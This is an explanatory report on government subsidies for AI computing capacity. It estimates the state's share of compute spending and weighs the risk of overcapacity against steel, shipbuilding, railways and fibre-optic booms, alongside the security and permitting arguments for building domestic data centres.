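# State-subsidised AI computing capacity: overbuilding, safety and international cooperation

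## What governments are paying for, and what overcapacity means

Governments in Europe, Asia and the Gulf now help pay for the data centres and chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips, counted at least 20 countries with such plans by mid-2025. The Economist's *Nvidia’s lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments* lists the reasons officials give. The European Commission wants to catch up with the United States. India worries that models trained on English text will not reflect its languages and values. Health officials want patient data to stay under domestic control, and small firms and research institutes want chips without waiting behind larger customers. Some governments also want the prestige of a national AI system.

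Each of these reasons can make sense for one country. It is harder to say what happens to prices, safety and international cooperation when many states subsidise the same kind of capacity at once. Similar support for steel, shipbuilding and solar panels often left the world with more capacity than buyers would pay for. A surplus of AI computing capacity could lower prices enough for more developers to afford it. It could also reduce profits, leaving less money for testing and safeguards, and governments with idle data centres to fill could find it harder to agree on limits. Demand may grow too fast for any of this to happen, or the states' contribution may be too small to matter. So it helps to know what governments are buying and how much of it.

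### Chips, models and who owns them

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Most of the chips are GPUs, which perform very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. In training, thousands of closely connected GPUs adjust a model's internal numbers over weeks or months until it performs well. Running the trained model for customers, which engineers call inference, then continues for as long as anyone uses it. Each request needs few chips and little time, but there are billions of requests, and the chips have to be located where they can respond quickly and where the law allows the customer's data to be sent.

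The company that owns the chips is often not the company that builds the model. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Developers also rent from competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second site, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The same analysis estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and that the five best-equipped developers together were probably using less than half. Much of the rest is used to recommend posts and advertisements, run smaller companies' models, or generate images and video.

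A subsidy for chips does not go directly to the developers training the most capable AI models. If it helps them at all, it does so by lowering the rent they pay for computing or shortening their wait for it. A national data centre can be full of hospital and university work and have no effect on frontier AI development.

### The forms of support

Headline totals for national programmes mix different kinds of money. Nandlall's *Sovereign AI strategies are converging on bottleneck blueprints* puts announced commitments across the US, Europe, the Gulf and Asia at nearly $1 trillion, but much of that consists of intentions and fundraising targets. Half the total is a single pledge of up to $500 billion by Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture with private partners.

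Grants are the simplest form of subsidy, and the European Union's funding for "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, is close to a grant. The EU opened the call for seven of them on 30 July 2026, with a headline figure of €30 billion. The EU and its member states hope to supply more than €10 billion, and Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* describes the other €20 billion as private money that the public share might attract. About €1 billion has actually been committed, as Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The EU also receives a share of the computing time in return for its money, which it passes on to start-ups, so the funding is not purely a grant.

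When a government provides equity, it becomes an owner of the company. Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), holds part of the AI company G42, and Saudi Arabia founded its own firm, Humain, in May 2025. The available figures are for planned purchases. The UAE intended to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best processors a year, and Saudi Arabia several hundred thousand over five years. An owner shares in the profits but also has a reason to rescue a failing company, and a company that expects to be rescued has less reason to stop building capacity.

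Cheap loans have so far gone more to power stations than to chips. In November 2025 the US Department of Energy signed a $1 billion loan to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. The loan is a firm commitment, but the subsidy is only the difference between the interest Constellation pays and what a bank would have charged, which is much less than $1 billion.

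American states rely on tax exemptions, which are not announced or budgeted as spending because they are revenue the state never collects. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100-megawatt data centre and estimates that losing typical state tax incentives would cost its owner roughly $300 million over the life of the site. That is about 60% of the cost of a one-year delay in opening, which the paper puts at more than $500 million.

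Their result on delay also matters for land and power. Britain's AI Growth Zones combine planning approval, environmental timelines, power purchase agreements and priority in the queue for a grid connection into one decision. This costs the Treasury little, but if it brings a large site into service a year earlier, it is worth more to the owner than an American tax exemption. France takes a similar approach. It announced €109 billion of AI infrastructure in 2025, and according to Nandlall, the French treasury contributed almost none of it. France instead offered investors nuclear power, prepared land and the president's attention.

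A government can also guarantee purchases. South Korea committed to securing 10,000 GPUs within a year for a national computing centre. The wider programme, public and private together, now covers more than 250,000 AI chips, but only the 10,000 are a state purchase with a deadline. In the Gulf, public agencies are the first customers of the state-backed data centres.

Vouchers and similar discounts go to the people who use compute. India pays part of the price when start-ups and researchers rent GPUs from approved private providers. In March 2024 its cabinet approved about 10,372 crore rupees (a little over $1 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission, of which compute is one part. Governments pay these subsidies only as users rent, so spending trails the announced amount by years and may never reach it.

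These forms of support affect capacity differently. Economists distinguish between entry subsidies, which help to found a firm; investment subsidies, which help it to expand its plant; and production subsidies, which pay part of the cost of each unit of output. Entry and investment subsidies add capacity. Production subsidies, such as cheap electricity, lower the cost of running existing plant, so they prolong any surplus. Vouchers raise demand, so if anything they shrink a surplus.

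### Japan's 800 billion yen overrun

Japan shows how much announced investment can exceed actual spending. Its growth plan, which runs to 2040, sets a target of 101.6 trillion yen in public and private investment for AI and chips, according to Yu (2026), in *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion*. The plan's flagship is Noetra, a company that SoftBank, Sony, Honda, NEC and 40 other firms set up to build an AI model for robots. The government promised Noetra up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years, according to Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*. It allocated 387.3 billion yen for the first year, less than half of one per cent of the 101.6 trillion, and tied the rest of the promised money to progress.

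On 21 November 2026 Nikkei Asia reported that Noetra's expected cost over the five years had risen from 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion yen. The increase of 800 billion yen, about $5 billion, is a projection, as Noetra is still buying its 27,500 Nvidia chips, plans to start building in April 2027 and expects to open in June 2028. Other outlets have since repeated the figure, among them Wong (2026), in *AI crunch spread*, who describes it instead as an overrun that the project disclosed. The fullest account of the Nikkei report outside Nikkei is 孙 (2026), *日本投资“AI国家队”成本激增*, an article in China's *Global Times*. It attributes the increase to a steep rise in the price of memory chips and a weaker yen, and adds that the cost may rise further.

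According to the same article, the Japanese state pays for Noetra's GPUs and its research. The 44 companies have so far put in about 1 billion yen, compared with the government's 387.3 billion. The treasury would therefore bear almost all of any overrun, unless Noetra buys fewer chips. A researcher at the Mitsubishi Research Institute, quoted in the article, already considered fewer than 30,000 GPUs far too few for a robot model of the size Japan plans.

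Noetra's costs rose because buyers worldwide want the same components, so the overrun is not a sign of surplus. Overcapacity becomes a danger if prices fall after 2028 and Japan has to compete with data centres that bought more cheaply.

### The state's share of the spending

Private companies are spending far more than governments. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the 2026 plans of five American firms at a total of $828 billion: $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet (Google's parent), about $170 billion for Microsoft, and up to $145 billion for Meta and $88 billion for SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total without SpaceX at $720–740 billion. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang,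 2026). In the third quarter, these four firms spent more than $210 billion, or $2.3 billion a day, which is about the size of Noetra's first-year allocation.

Private companies have also promised more than they have paid. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have signed future commitments of over $3 trillion for data centres, leases and energy. To compare like with like, this section uses one year's spending rather than these commitments.

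Firm commitments of $2.4 billion from Japan and about €1 billion from the EU come to about $3.6 billion, or 0.4% of $828 billion. That is too low, since it leaves out the Gulf and South Korea. A deliberately generous count assumes that plans will be carried out in full and treats multi-year programmes as if they fell within one year. It uses a price of $35,000 per chip, based on Colossus, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) says had 200,000 chips and $7 billion of hardware in March 2025.

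| Programme | How the figure arises | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Noetra | First-year allocation | 2.4 |
| EU gigafactories | All €10 billion of hoped-for public money in one year | 12.0 |
| UAE | 500,000 chips at $35,000, all at state expense | 17.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 400,000 chips over five years, one year's worth | 2.8 |
| South Korea | 250,000 chips at $35,000, private ones included | 8.8 |
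| Total | | 43.5 |

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy put worldwide spending on data centres by companies and governments in 2026 at almost $1 trillion. The $43.5 billion is a little over 4% of that. Newer chips cost more than those in Colossus, but doubling the price per chip would raise the share only to about 7%.

Tax exemptions are the largest omission. Colossus needed 300 megawatts, which puts its hardware cost at about $2.3 billion per 100 megawatts, and an exemption worth $300 million is 13% of that. Thirteen percent of the whole $828 billion is $108 billion, which would raise the state's share to about 15%. That figure is surely too high, because the relief accrues over the life of a site and some construction is in places that offer no exemption.

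Two other measures give similar ceilings. NewKerala's *NVIDIA CEO* reports that Nvidia's finance chief put the company's "sovereign AI" sales above $30 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. That was about 14% of its total revenue of $215.9 billion. But the countries that contributed most include France, where the treasury paid for almost nothing, so the label evidently covers private buyers too. The second measure is ownership. In Epoch AI's data on large AI computing clusters, the private share of capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public share, including universities, fell below 20%. Private capacity was growing 2.7-fold a year and public capacity 1.8-fold. Another year at those rates would reduce a public share of 20% to 14%.

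Outside China, direct state money is probably between 1% and 5% of the total, and 15% is a reasonable upper limit if tax relief is included. In China the state's share is much larger. This limits every comparison with steel or shipbuilding, because if the world ends up with too much compute, private investors will have built most of it. Governments can still oversupply a small local market or fund one project almost alone, as Japan does, and private builders may take more risk if they expect a government to back them.

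### When spare capacity becomes overcapacity

Overcapacity is capacity that persistently exceeds what buyers will purchase at prices that cover its full cost. Full cost includes the price of the equipment, whereas running cost is only what the owner would save by switching the equipment off.

Colossus illustrates the gap between full cost and running cost. Google assigns its servers a useful life of about six years. At $35,000 per chip, spread over six years of continuous use, the hardware costs 67 cents an hour. Each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, which adds 12 cents an hour at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Leaving out buildings, staff and interest, the full cost is therefore 79 cents an hour and the running cost is 12 cents. At any rent between those two figures, the owner loses money on the purchase but still does better to leave the chip on, so a surplus does not clear quickly.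 The hardware cost per hour sold also depends on utilisation, the share of installed capacity in use. If customers take only half the hours, it rises to $1.33.

Chips can be idle without there being overcapacity, because operators keep some spare for busy periods and new chips take months to install. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were operating. On those figures, between a fifth and two-fifths of the capacity sold was idle because of fast growth.

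A surplus can also be cyclical, ending when demand recovers. The damage depends on how long it lasts relative to the life of the equipment. Three years of weak demand is a small part of a steelworks' life but half of a server's, so a cyclical slump in compute may hurt a server's owner nearly as much as a lasting one.

Mismatched capacity stands idle because it is the wrong kind or in the wrong place, while buyers elsewhere go short. A training cluster in a remote region with cheap power may have no tenants while banks in the capital wait for chips nearby. National totals hide this, and so do overall prices, which can rise while particular sites sit empty. Rents are rising, with the spot price of Nvidia's B200 chip up 28% between May and November 2026, according to Wong. There is no general surplus of compute at present, but people disagree about whether one is coming.

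### Five industries compared

For the four older industries the entries below are orders of magnitude.

| | Equipment life | Tradability | Demand growth | State share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | Decades; a furnace needs relining every 15–20 years | High; about a quarter of output crosses a border | 0–2% a year | High in China, lower in most rich countries |
| Ships | Decades for a yard | Nearly complete; owners order from any country | Weak trend, violent cycles | High during the expansions in Japan, South Korea and China |
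| Solar panels | Often under ten years before newer designs overtake a production line | High | Over 20% a year for the past decade | Mostly private firms, with heavy local-government support in China |
| Airports | 30–50 years | None | 4–5% a year outside crises | Majority in most countries |
| Compute | About 6 years for servers, 7–40 for data centres | Partial; customers can rent across borders where law and distance allow | Installed stock tripled in 2025 | 1–5% directly, at most about 15% with tax relief, outside China |

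Demand growth makes the largest difference. Suppose an industry has 50% more capacity than it needs. If demand grows 2% a year, it takes about 20 years to catch up. If demand triples every year, it takes between four and five months. The tripling in the table, though, counts chips delivered, which buyers ordered earlier. Nvidia's data centre revenue was still up 110% on the year in its latest quarter, so the slowdown has not begun. If it comes, the chips already on order will still arrive. Solar panel manufacturers overbuilt even though demand grew quickly for years, so fast growth does not rule out overcapacity.

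Who is harmed by overcapacity depends on how easily the product can be traded across borders. Subsidised steel lowers prices wherever it is sold, so one government's subsidy creates problems for other countries, whereas an empty airport hurts mainly the taxpayers who funded it. Compute is between the two, and governments partly determine how tradable it is. Rules that keep public data inside the country make it less tradable, because idle chips in one country then cannot serve customers in another.

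## The argument that subsidised compute will repeat the history of steel

The comparison between AI and steel is older than most national compute programmes. Aaronson (2024), who studies trade and data policy at George Washington University, thinks AI could also end up with overcapacity. In *AI could become the ‘new steel’ as overcapacity risk goes unnoticed*, Aaronson recalled that governments protected their steelmakers because they thought steel was essential to growth and defence, and kept protecting them after the world had more steel than it needed.

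### From national investment to a global surplus

Her argument starts from the good reasons each government has to spend money on AI. Many economists regard AI as a general-purpose technology that can raise productivity across the economy, and officials regard it as vital to national security. According to a 2023 review of policies reported to the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries), more than 60 countries were already spending public money on it. But no government is responsible for the total, and together they could supply more AI than customers want to buy.

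Countries trying to keep their market share might then dump the surplus, which means selling it abroad below cost or below the price at home. Cheap AI would be easier for criminals to obtain. Because developers need a great deal of capital, some firms or governments might drop safeguards to attract or keep investors. Governments might also hoard data and restrict access to technology, which would make it harder to work together on problems such as climate change. The money spent on AI would be unavailable for other technologies.

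Aaronson presents all of this as possible rather than likely, and she writes about AI capacity in general. Compute fits some of the steps better than others. Nobody can ship a data centre abroad, but its owner can rent chips to foreign customers below full cost, or sell them access to a model that runs on those chips. The harms to safeguards and cooperation could occur without a surplus, and a surplus would not prove that they were coming. A developer short of capital may cut testing even when every chip is in use, and governments tend to hoard what is scarce.

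### Reserving compute for domestic users

*The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) examines how governments favour their own AI industries. The economist Joan Robinson used "beggar-thy-neighbour" in the 1930s for policies that benefit one country at the expense of others. Aaronson's most extreme example is the United States, which has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Subsidised compute is a milder case. The EU opens its "AI factories", publicly funded supercomputing centres, only to European users. An American pilot scheme gives computing time only to researchers in the United States, and 17 Chinese city governments have promised start-ups vouchers to spend in state-run data centres. Aaronson thinks such schemes may distort trade if they exclude foreigners, though governments did not design them to do so. She adds that most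 countries have no such policies.

Reserving capacity for domestic users makes overbuilding more likely, because countries cannot share what they reserve. Suppose two countries each need 100 units of compute at their busiest hour and 60 at other times, and their busiest hours do not coincide. They need 160 units in total if they share, but 200, a quarter more, if they build separately. But chips that foreigners may not rent cannot undercut foreign prices, so the policies in Aaronson's 2025 paper make the dumping described in her 2024 article less likely.

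### A glut built by private companies

MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, is much more certain that a surplus is coming, and he expects private investors, led by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, to build it. He accepts that data centres are scarce now, but he sees the same kind of bubble as in railways and internet networks, which attracted more investment than their customers could support. In his account, prices and supply then collapse until they balance again, and this time the collapse will be large enough to damage the whole economy. He thinks American policymakers can do little to prevent it, because investors are free to invest where they expect the best return.

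The market figures he cites suggest that a glut would not begin before 2029 unless demand falls short of forecasts. Morgan Stanley expects demand for data centre capacity to exceed new supply by 5 gigawatts in 2027 (about 56 gigawatts against 51) and by 18 gigawatts in 2028 (86 against 68). Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

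The glut MacCarthy describes also ends differently from steel's. After a private bubble, bankrupt owners sell their assets cheaply and the worst sites shut, whereas steel plants can stay open for decades without covering their full cost. The steel comparison is strongest if it combines his account with Aaronson's, so that private investors overbuild and governments that have declared compute essential to security refuse to let the surplus capacity close. For that to happen, states need a reason to subsidise even though they would do better if they all held back, and a reason to keep paying once the losses begin.

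### Why states subsidise when both would gain from restraint

*Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1985) models a subsidy as a way for a government to change the terms on which its firm competes with a foreign one. In a simple example, two firms, one in country A and one in country B, sell the same product to a third country. Each unit costs $40 to make, and the price is $100 minus the total number of units sold. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the other's sales as given. If a firm's government pays it a subsidy of *s* dollars per unit and its rival receives *r*, the firm's most profitable quantity is (60 + 2*s* − *r*)/3.

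Without subsidies, each firm sells 20 units at $60 and earns $400. If country A alone pays its firm $12 a unit, that firm expands to 28 units, the price falls to $56, and country B's firm cuts back to 16 units. A's firm earns $784, of which taxpayers supplied $336, leaving the country a net $448. B's firm earns $256. If both governments pay the $12, each firm sells 24 units at $52 and earns $576, but $288 of that comes from its own taxpayers.

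| Net gain to each country | B does not subsidise | B subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| A does not subsidise | A $400, B $400 | A $256, B $448 |
| A subsidises | A $448, B $256 | A $288, B $288 |

A is better off subsidising whatever B does. It gets $448 instead of $400 if B does not subsidise, and $288 instead of $256 if B does. B faces the same choice, so both subsidise and get $288 each, although they would have got $400 each if neither had. Spencer and Brander (2008), in *Strategic trade policy*, describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. Spencer and Brander's *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* finds a similar result for research subsidies. These are closer than export subsidies to national compute programmes, which mostly help firms to invest and seldom reward exports.

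The dilemma harms the two exporting countries, but not necessarily the world. In the example, buyers in the third country gain $352 from the lower price, more than the $224 that A and B lose between them. There is also no overcapacity yet, since the price of $52 is still well above the full cost of $40. Overcapacity arises only if demand falls short of what the firms expected. Suppose that $30 of the $40 was spent on equipment, and that once both firms have built, demand weakens so that any given quantity sells for $30 less per unit. The 48 units then sell at $22 each, enough to cover the running cost of $10 but far below full cost. Without subsidies, 40 units would have sold at $30, also below full cost, so the subsidies deepen a slump that the bad forecast causes.

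The theory has limits that matter for compute. As Neary (1999) notes, a subsidy benefits the country that grants it when firms compete on quantity, but not when they compete on price. Data centre operators order chips long before they can use them, so at that stage they compete on quantity. Once the chips are running, operators compete on price, and most of a subsidy goes to their customers. The theory also assumes that the home firm keeps the extra profit, but a country that fills its data centres with imported Nvidia chips passes much of its subsidy to an American company. Such a country may still find it worthwhile to match its neighbours for security reasons, but not for the profits in the table.

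### Why losses do not close the plants

A firm has a soft budget constraint when it expects the state to cover its losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term to describe state-owned firms in socialist economies, which rarely closed however much they lost. Expecting this support also affects what firms build. For example, a plant might cost $100 million and earn $150 million over its life if demand is strong or $40 million if it is weak, with equal odds. On average it earns $95 million, so a firm that bears its own losses will not build it. If the firm expects the state to cover half of the $60 million loss when demand is weak, the average rises to $110 million, so the firm builds the plant.

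Governments pay to keep steel mills open because closing one hurts a few people badly and all at once. The town loses its main employer, local banks lose a borrower and the local government loses tax revenue. The cost of keeping the mill open is spread thinly across taxpayers and competitors elsewhere, who have to sell at lower prices. A province that closes its mill bears the local damage, while mills in other provinces get most of the benefit from higher prices, so each province has reason to wait for another to close its mill first.

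The OECD (2026) counted 59 local support programmes for steel in China in 2025, concentrated in the eastern and coastal provinces where steel matters most to local industry. Yunhe County in Zhejiang pays steelmakers up to 2.3% of their annual sales, plus a bonus for each tonne above an agreed level. Guangxi rewards firms, including those in "difficult industries" such as steel, for raising the value of their output year on year. Both policies conflict with the central government's campaign against ruinous price competition.

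The direct subsidy from cheap credit is small compared with the amount lent. By early 2025, steelmakers in Hebei and one of their customers had borrowed 15.8 billion yuan for cleaner production, at interest rates up to 1.5 percentage points below those on comparable loans. The subsidy is therefore worth at most about 240 million yuan a year. The OECD objects that the banks did not require borrowers to close anything in return, so a firm that might have shrunk or left the industry can modernise and stay.

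Beijing has tried to force closures. From 2021 it generally required steelmakers to shut more capacity than they built, but some complied by giving up old plants that were barely running or already idle. The government suspended the scheme in 2024. A draft replacement would require steelmakers to close 1.5 tonnes of capacity for each tonne they add at works with blast furnaces, and to prove that the closed plant had been operating.

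Governments also keep and build steel plants for security. India's government treats steel as strategically important, and Vietnam plans to become self-sufficient in it over the next 25 years. Steel capacity is hard to cut because a blast furnace takes decades to repay its cost and has to run continuously between relinings, so its owner cannot easily shut it down for a bad year. The security argument applies to compute too, but owners can switch chips off in minutes. A finished data centre also employs few people, so jobs are a weaker reason for rescue than they are in a steel town.

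### Steel's record

The 2025 capacity figures below come from the OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs*, and the 2025 output and demand figures come from its *Steel market and industry prospects*.

| Million tonnes, 2025 | Capacity | Output | Demand | Capacity minus demand | Output as share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,136 | 961 | 831 | 305 | 85% |
| India | 185 | 164 | 164 | 22 | 89% |
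| OECD members | 637 | 426 | 451 | 186 | 67% |
| World | 2,445 | 1,851 | 1,805 | 640 | 76% |

The 640 million tonnes usually quoted as excess steel capacity is the gap between capacity and demand. China accounts for nearly half of it, yet Chinese plants are busier than those in OECD countries. Exports explain much of the difference. China exported a record 131 million tonnes in 2025, two and a half times as much as in 2020, and the OECD's *International efforts to address the steel crisis are intensifying* argues that these sales displace production in the importing countries. Part of the surplus that China's subsidies support therefore appears as idle plants in other countries. But OECD members also have 186 million tonnes more capacity than their own buyers need, so Chinese policy does not explain all of the excess.

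The surplus is still growing. Capacity reached 2,533 million tonnes in the first half of 2026 while demand fell by 1.6%, according to OECD steel committee figures reported in *Global steel excess capacity could exceed 700 million tonnes* (Silva, 2026). The annualised increase of 88 million tonnes was the largest since 2013. These totals are approximate. In November 2025 the committee expected capacity to reach 2,547 million tonnes by the end of that year, according to the European trade association EUROMETAL (2026), but the OECD later put the figure about 100 million tonnes lower.

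India has added the most steelmaking capacity in recent years. Its capacity grew by 41 million tonnes between 2021 and 2025, more than the net increase for the whole world, while China's fell by 11 million. Most of India's expansion met rising demand at home. But the government set its target of 300 million tonnes by 2030–31 expecting more demand than the OECD now projects, and meeting that target would leave about 90 million tonnes unused. China is expanding again, with up to 39 million tonnes of new capacity due by 2028, not counting any closures. Worldwide, companies have announced up to 139 million tonnes for 2026 to 2028, though only a third is under construction or otherwise firmly committed.

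In 2024 the median Chinese steel firm received 15 times as much support in grants, cheap loans and tax concessions, relative to its assets, as the median firm elsewhere. In its statistical work, the OECD finds that heavily subsidised steelmakers gain market share even when they are less profitable, less efficient and more indebted than their competitors. Other governments mostly help with running costs. Algeria sells natural gas for less than a tenth of the price that would cover its cost, and India pays makers of specialty steel 4% to 12% of the value of their additional output. Production subsidies like these help to prolong the surplus. Governments now discuss the surplus in the Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity, but it has persisted despite repeated attempts to reduce it.

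### What would have to be true of compute

The comparison with steel holds only if compute, like steel, is interchangeable enough for a surplus in one place to lower prices in another. Steel comes in about 3,500 grades, but mills can switch between many of them. When Chinese construction slowed, for example, producers moved from reinforcing bars to flat steel and exported it. An hour on a given type of GPU is also much the same wherever the chip is located. However, a scattered collection of chips that answers customers' requests cannot train a large model, and data laws prevent some customers from using compute abroad. How far one kind of compute can replace another is disputed and varies by use.

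A surplus lasts longer when the equipment is durable. Servers have a useful life of about six years, but the world's AI chips are not evenly mixed in age. If the stock has been tripling every year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. If owners stopped buying, a surplus as large as steel's, 26% of capacity, would then take more than four years to retire, compared with about a year and a half if ages were evenly mixed and a sixth of the stock retired each year. Better chips could speed this up by making old ones too expensive to run. The buildings and power connections last much longer than the chips, and their owners will be tempted to refill them.

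Of the argument's premises, slow demand growth is the one that least fits compute today. The OECD expects steel demand to grow by 0.9% a year until 2030, while the stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 and customers still could not get as much compute as they wanted. But steel also grew quickly in the past. China's output rose roughly eightfold between 2000 and 2020 as its mills expanded to supply a construction boom that has since ended, and Chinese demand fell by 6.9% in 2025 alone. In the 1970s, optimistic forecasts drew investment into new steelworks around the world, which were starting production when the first oil shock hit. Compute could follow steel if demand growth slows sharply after companies have ordered the chips. Those who expect a glut and those who do not disagree mainly about whether this will happen.

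The last premise, a large state share, holds in China. Governments elsewhere pay for too little of the investment to create a world surplus by themselves, but they could prolong one that private investors had created. A government that would never have paid for a large data centre could easily afford to keep it open. At the 12 cents per chip per hour estimated for Colossus, electricity for 100,000 chips costs about $105 million a year, while the chips cost $3.5 billion to buy.

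## The argument for building ahead of demand

Other analysts want countries to build faster. Some think compute is scarce and strategically important, so a country that waits for demand will end up with too little. Others expect investors to overbuild and lose money, but think society will keep something useful, as it did after the railway and fibre-optic booms. Neither argument is enough on its own to justify subsidies.

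### Faster permits instead of subsidies

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue that democracies should host most of the world's AI compute, because the host country can tax it, regulate it and decide who uses it. They say they want to move construction towards democracies, not speed up the whole buildout.

They base their advice on a model of a 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. They assume that the owner rents out Nvidia's GB200 chips, initially at $10 an hour, keeps them 70% busy, replaces them every four years and runs the site for twelve. The model adds each year's revenue minus costs to the site's value at the end, discounting future amounts by about 6% a year after inflation. An American site is worth about $10 billion on this basis. They then change one assumption at a time.

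| Change | Loss of value, $ million |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | 338 |
| Moderate tariff on servers | 172 |
| Hot climate, which raises cooling costs | 60 |

The model's result for delay mostly reflects discounting. At a discount rate of 6%, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth $566 million less today, close to the model's $543 million. Differences in land and labour costs matter little, because chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the investment and cost much the same everywhere. Building times vary much more. It takes about 22 months to get from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

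The authors therefore want governments to speed up permits and grid connections. Grid operators could charge developers to stay in the queue, since industry insiders report that developers withdraw two-thirds of data centre requests when they have to pay. Operators could also connect sites early if the owners agree to use less power at peak times. The International Energy Agency estimates that reducing demand 1% of the time would make room for about 110 gigawatts of new data centres in the United States and the EU.

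Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy oppose spending scarce public money on a lucrative industry. They argue that a project will earn enough without help if it can get online. India's 20-year tax holiday could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a 100-megawatt site, about as much as opening a year earlier, but it would cost the treasury a lot. They expect the EU's gigafactories to steer capital into projects that take much longer than commercial ones. They accept targeted support for makers of transformers and turbines if a lack of investment is holding back production.

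The model assumes that customers will be there, and 5% more revenue raises the value of a site by about 8.5%. If the same ratio holds for losses, a lasting fall in revenue of little more than 3% would reduce that value as much as a year's delay. Speed is therefore the most valuable thing a government can offer only if prices hold up.

Power may no longer be the tightest limit either. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the supply of data centres had improved considerably by early 2026, and chip production had become the constraint. In that case, a country that speeds up its permits mainly attracts chips that would have gone elsewhere. This serves the Carnegie paper's aim of changing where compute is located, but adds little to any world surplus. Voters may be harder to persuade. In November 2026 they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in the United States,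 according to *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026).

### The security case for domestic capacity

A country that rents its compute abroad can lose access through sanctions, export controls, a supplier's decision or an attack. It cannot stockpile AI services as it does oil, and it cannot build replacement capacity quickly. A data centre takes two to three and a half years to build. New data centres also wait up to ten years for a grid connection in the Netherlands and up to seven in Germany, and large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America. A government that wants compute in a crisis has to build it beforehand, even if some of it then stands idle.

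Idle capacity of this kind works like insurance, and a modest amount is affordable. At the estimated hardware cost for Colossus of 67 cents per chip per hour, a reserve of 10,000 chips would cost about $59 million a year while switched off. But hospitals, ministries and armed forces need much less compute than the commercial market, so the insurance argument supports a reserve, not a national industry.

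The Carnegie paper goes further and suggests that a country or bloc with even a single-digit share of world supply could gain influence like that of OPEC's oil exporters if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. This works only while compute is scarce, because in a glut customers would move to another supplier.

The authors acknowledge that domestic data centres do not make a country independent. The chips and most of the models are still foreign. Chips already in place would keep running for several years if the supplier cut the country off, but the models would fall behind without updates. Data centres can also be attacked. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon sites in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. The authors would rather spread capacity among allies, which would also reduce duplication, than have each country try to be self-sufficient.

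### What railways and fibre-optic cables left behind

Railways and internet networks, which MacCarthy cites as warnings, are also used to defend overbuilding. The economist Carlota Perez argued in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that speculative booms pay for networks that cautious investors would build slowly or not at all. After the crash the networks remain, and other industries develop around them. William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, makes a similar case in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012).

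In Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s, Parliament approved thousands of miles of new line within a few years, and some of the lines competed for the same traffic. Many investors had paid only a deposit on their shares and had to pay the rest during construction, while share prices were falling. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Companies never built roughly a third of the approved lines, but trains ran on the others as soon as they opened, so there was little idle track to reuse. Passenger numbers more than doubled during the 1850s. Shareholders lost money because the lines had cost too much for the fares they brought in.

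The American transcontinental railways are a closer parallel to a national compute programme, because the federal government supported several of them with land and loans. The Union Pacific and the Northern Pacific both went bankrupt in 1893, but their trains kept running while creditors reorganised the companies. The historian Richard White nevertheless argues in *Railroaded* (2011) that the country built most of these lines too early, and that waiting would have avoided much waste and harm.

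Fibre took longer to come into use. After the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the American market to more competition, telecoms companies invested roughly $500 billion in about five years, much of it borrowed. Industry executives claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light down a single fibre, so each cable could carry far more than its builders had planned. By 2002 companies were using only a few per cent of the strands. Global Crossing listed $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt that January, and an Asian buyer later bought 61.5% of the company for $250 million. Most of the fibre was still unused in 2005. Google and others bought some of it cheaply, and online video later helped to fill the networks, so reuse took between five and ten years.

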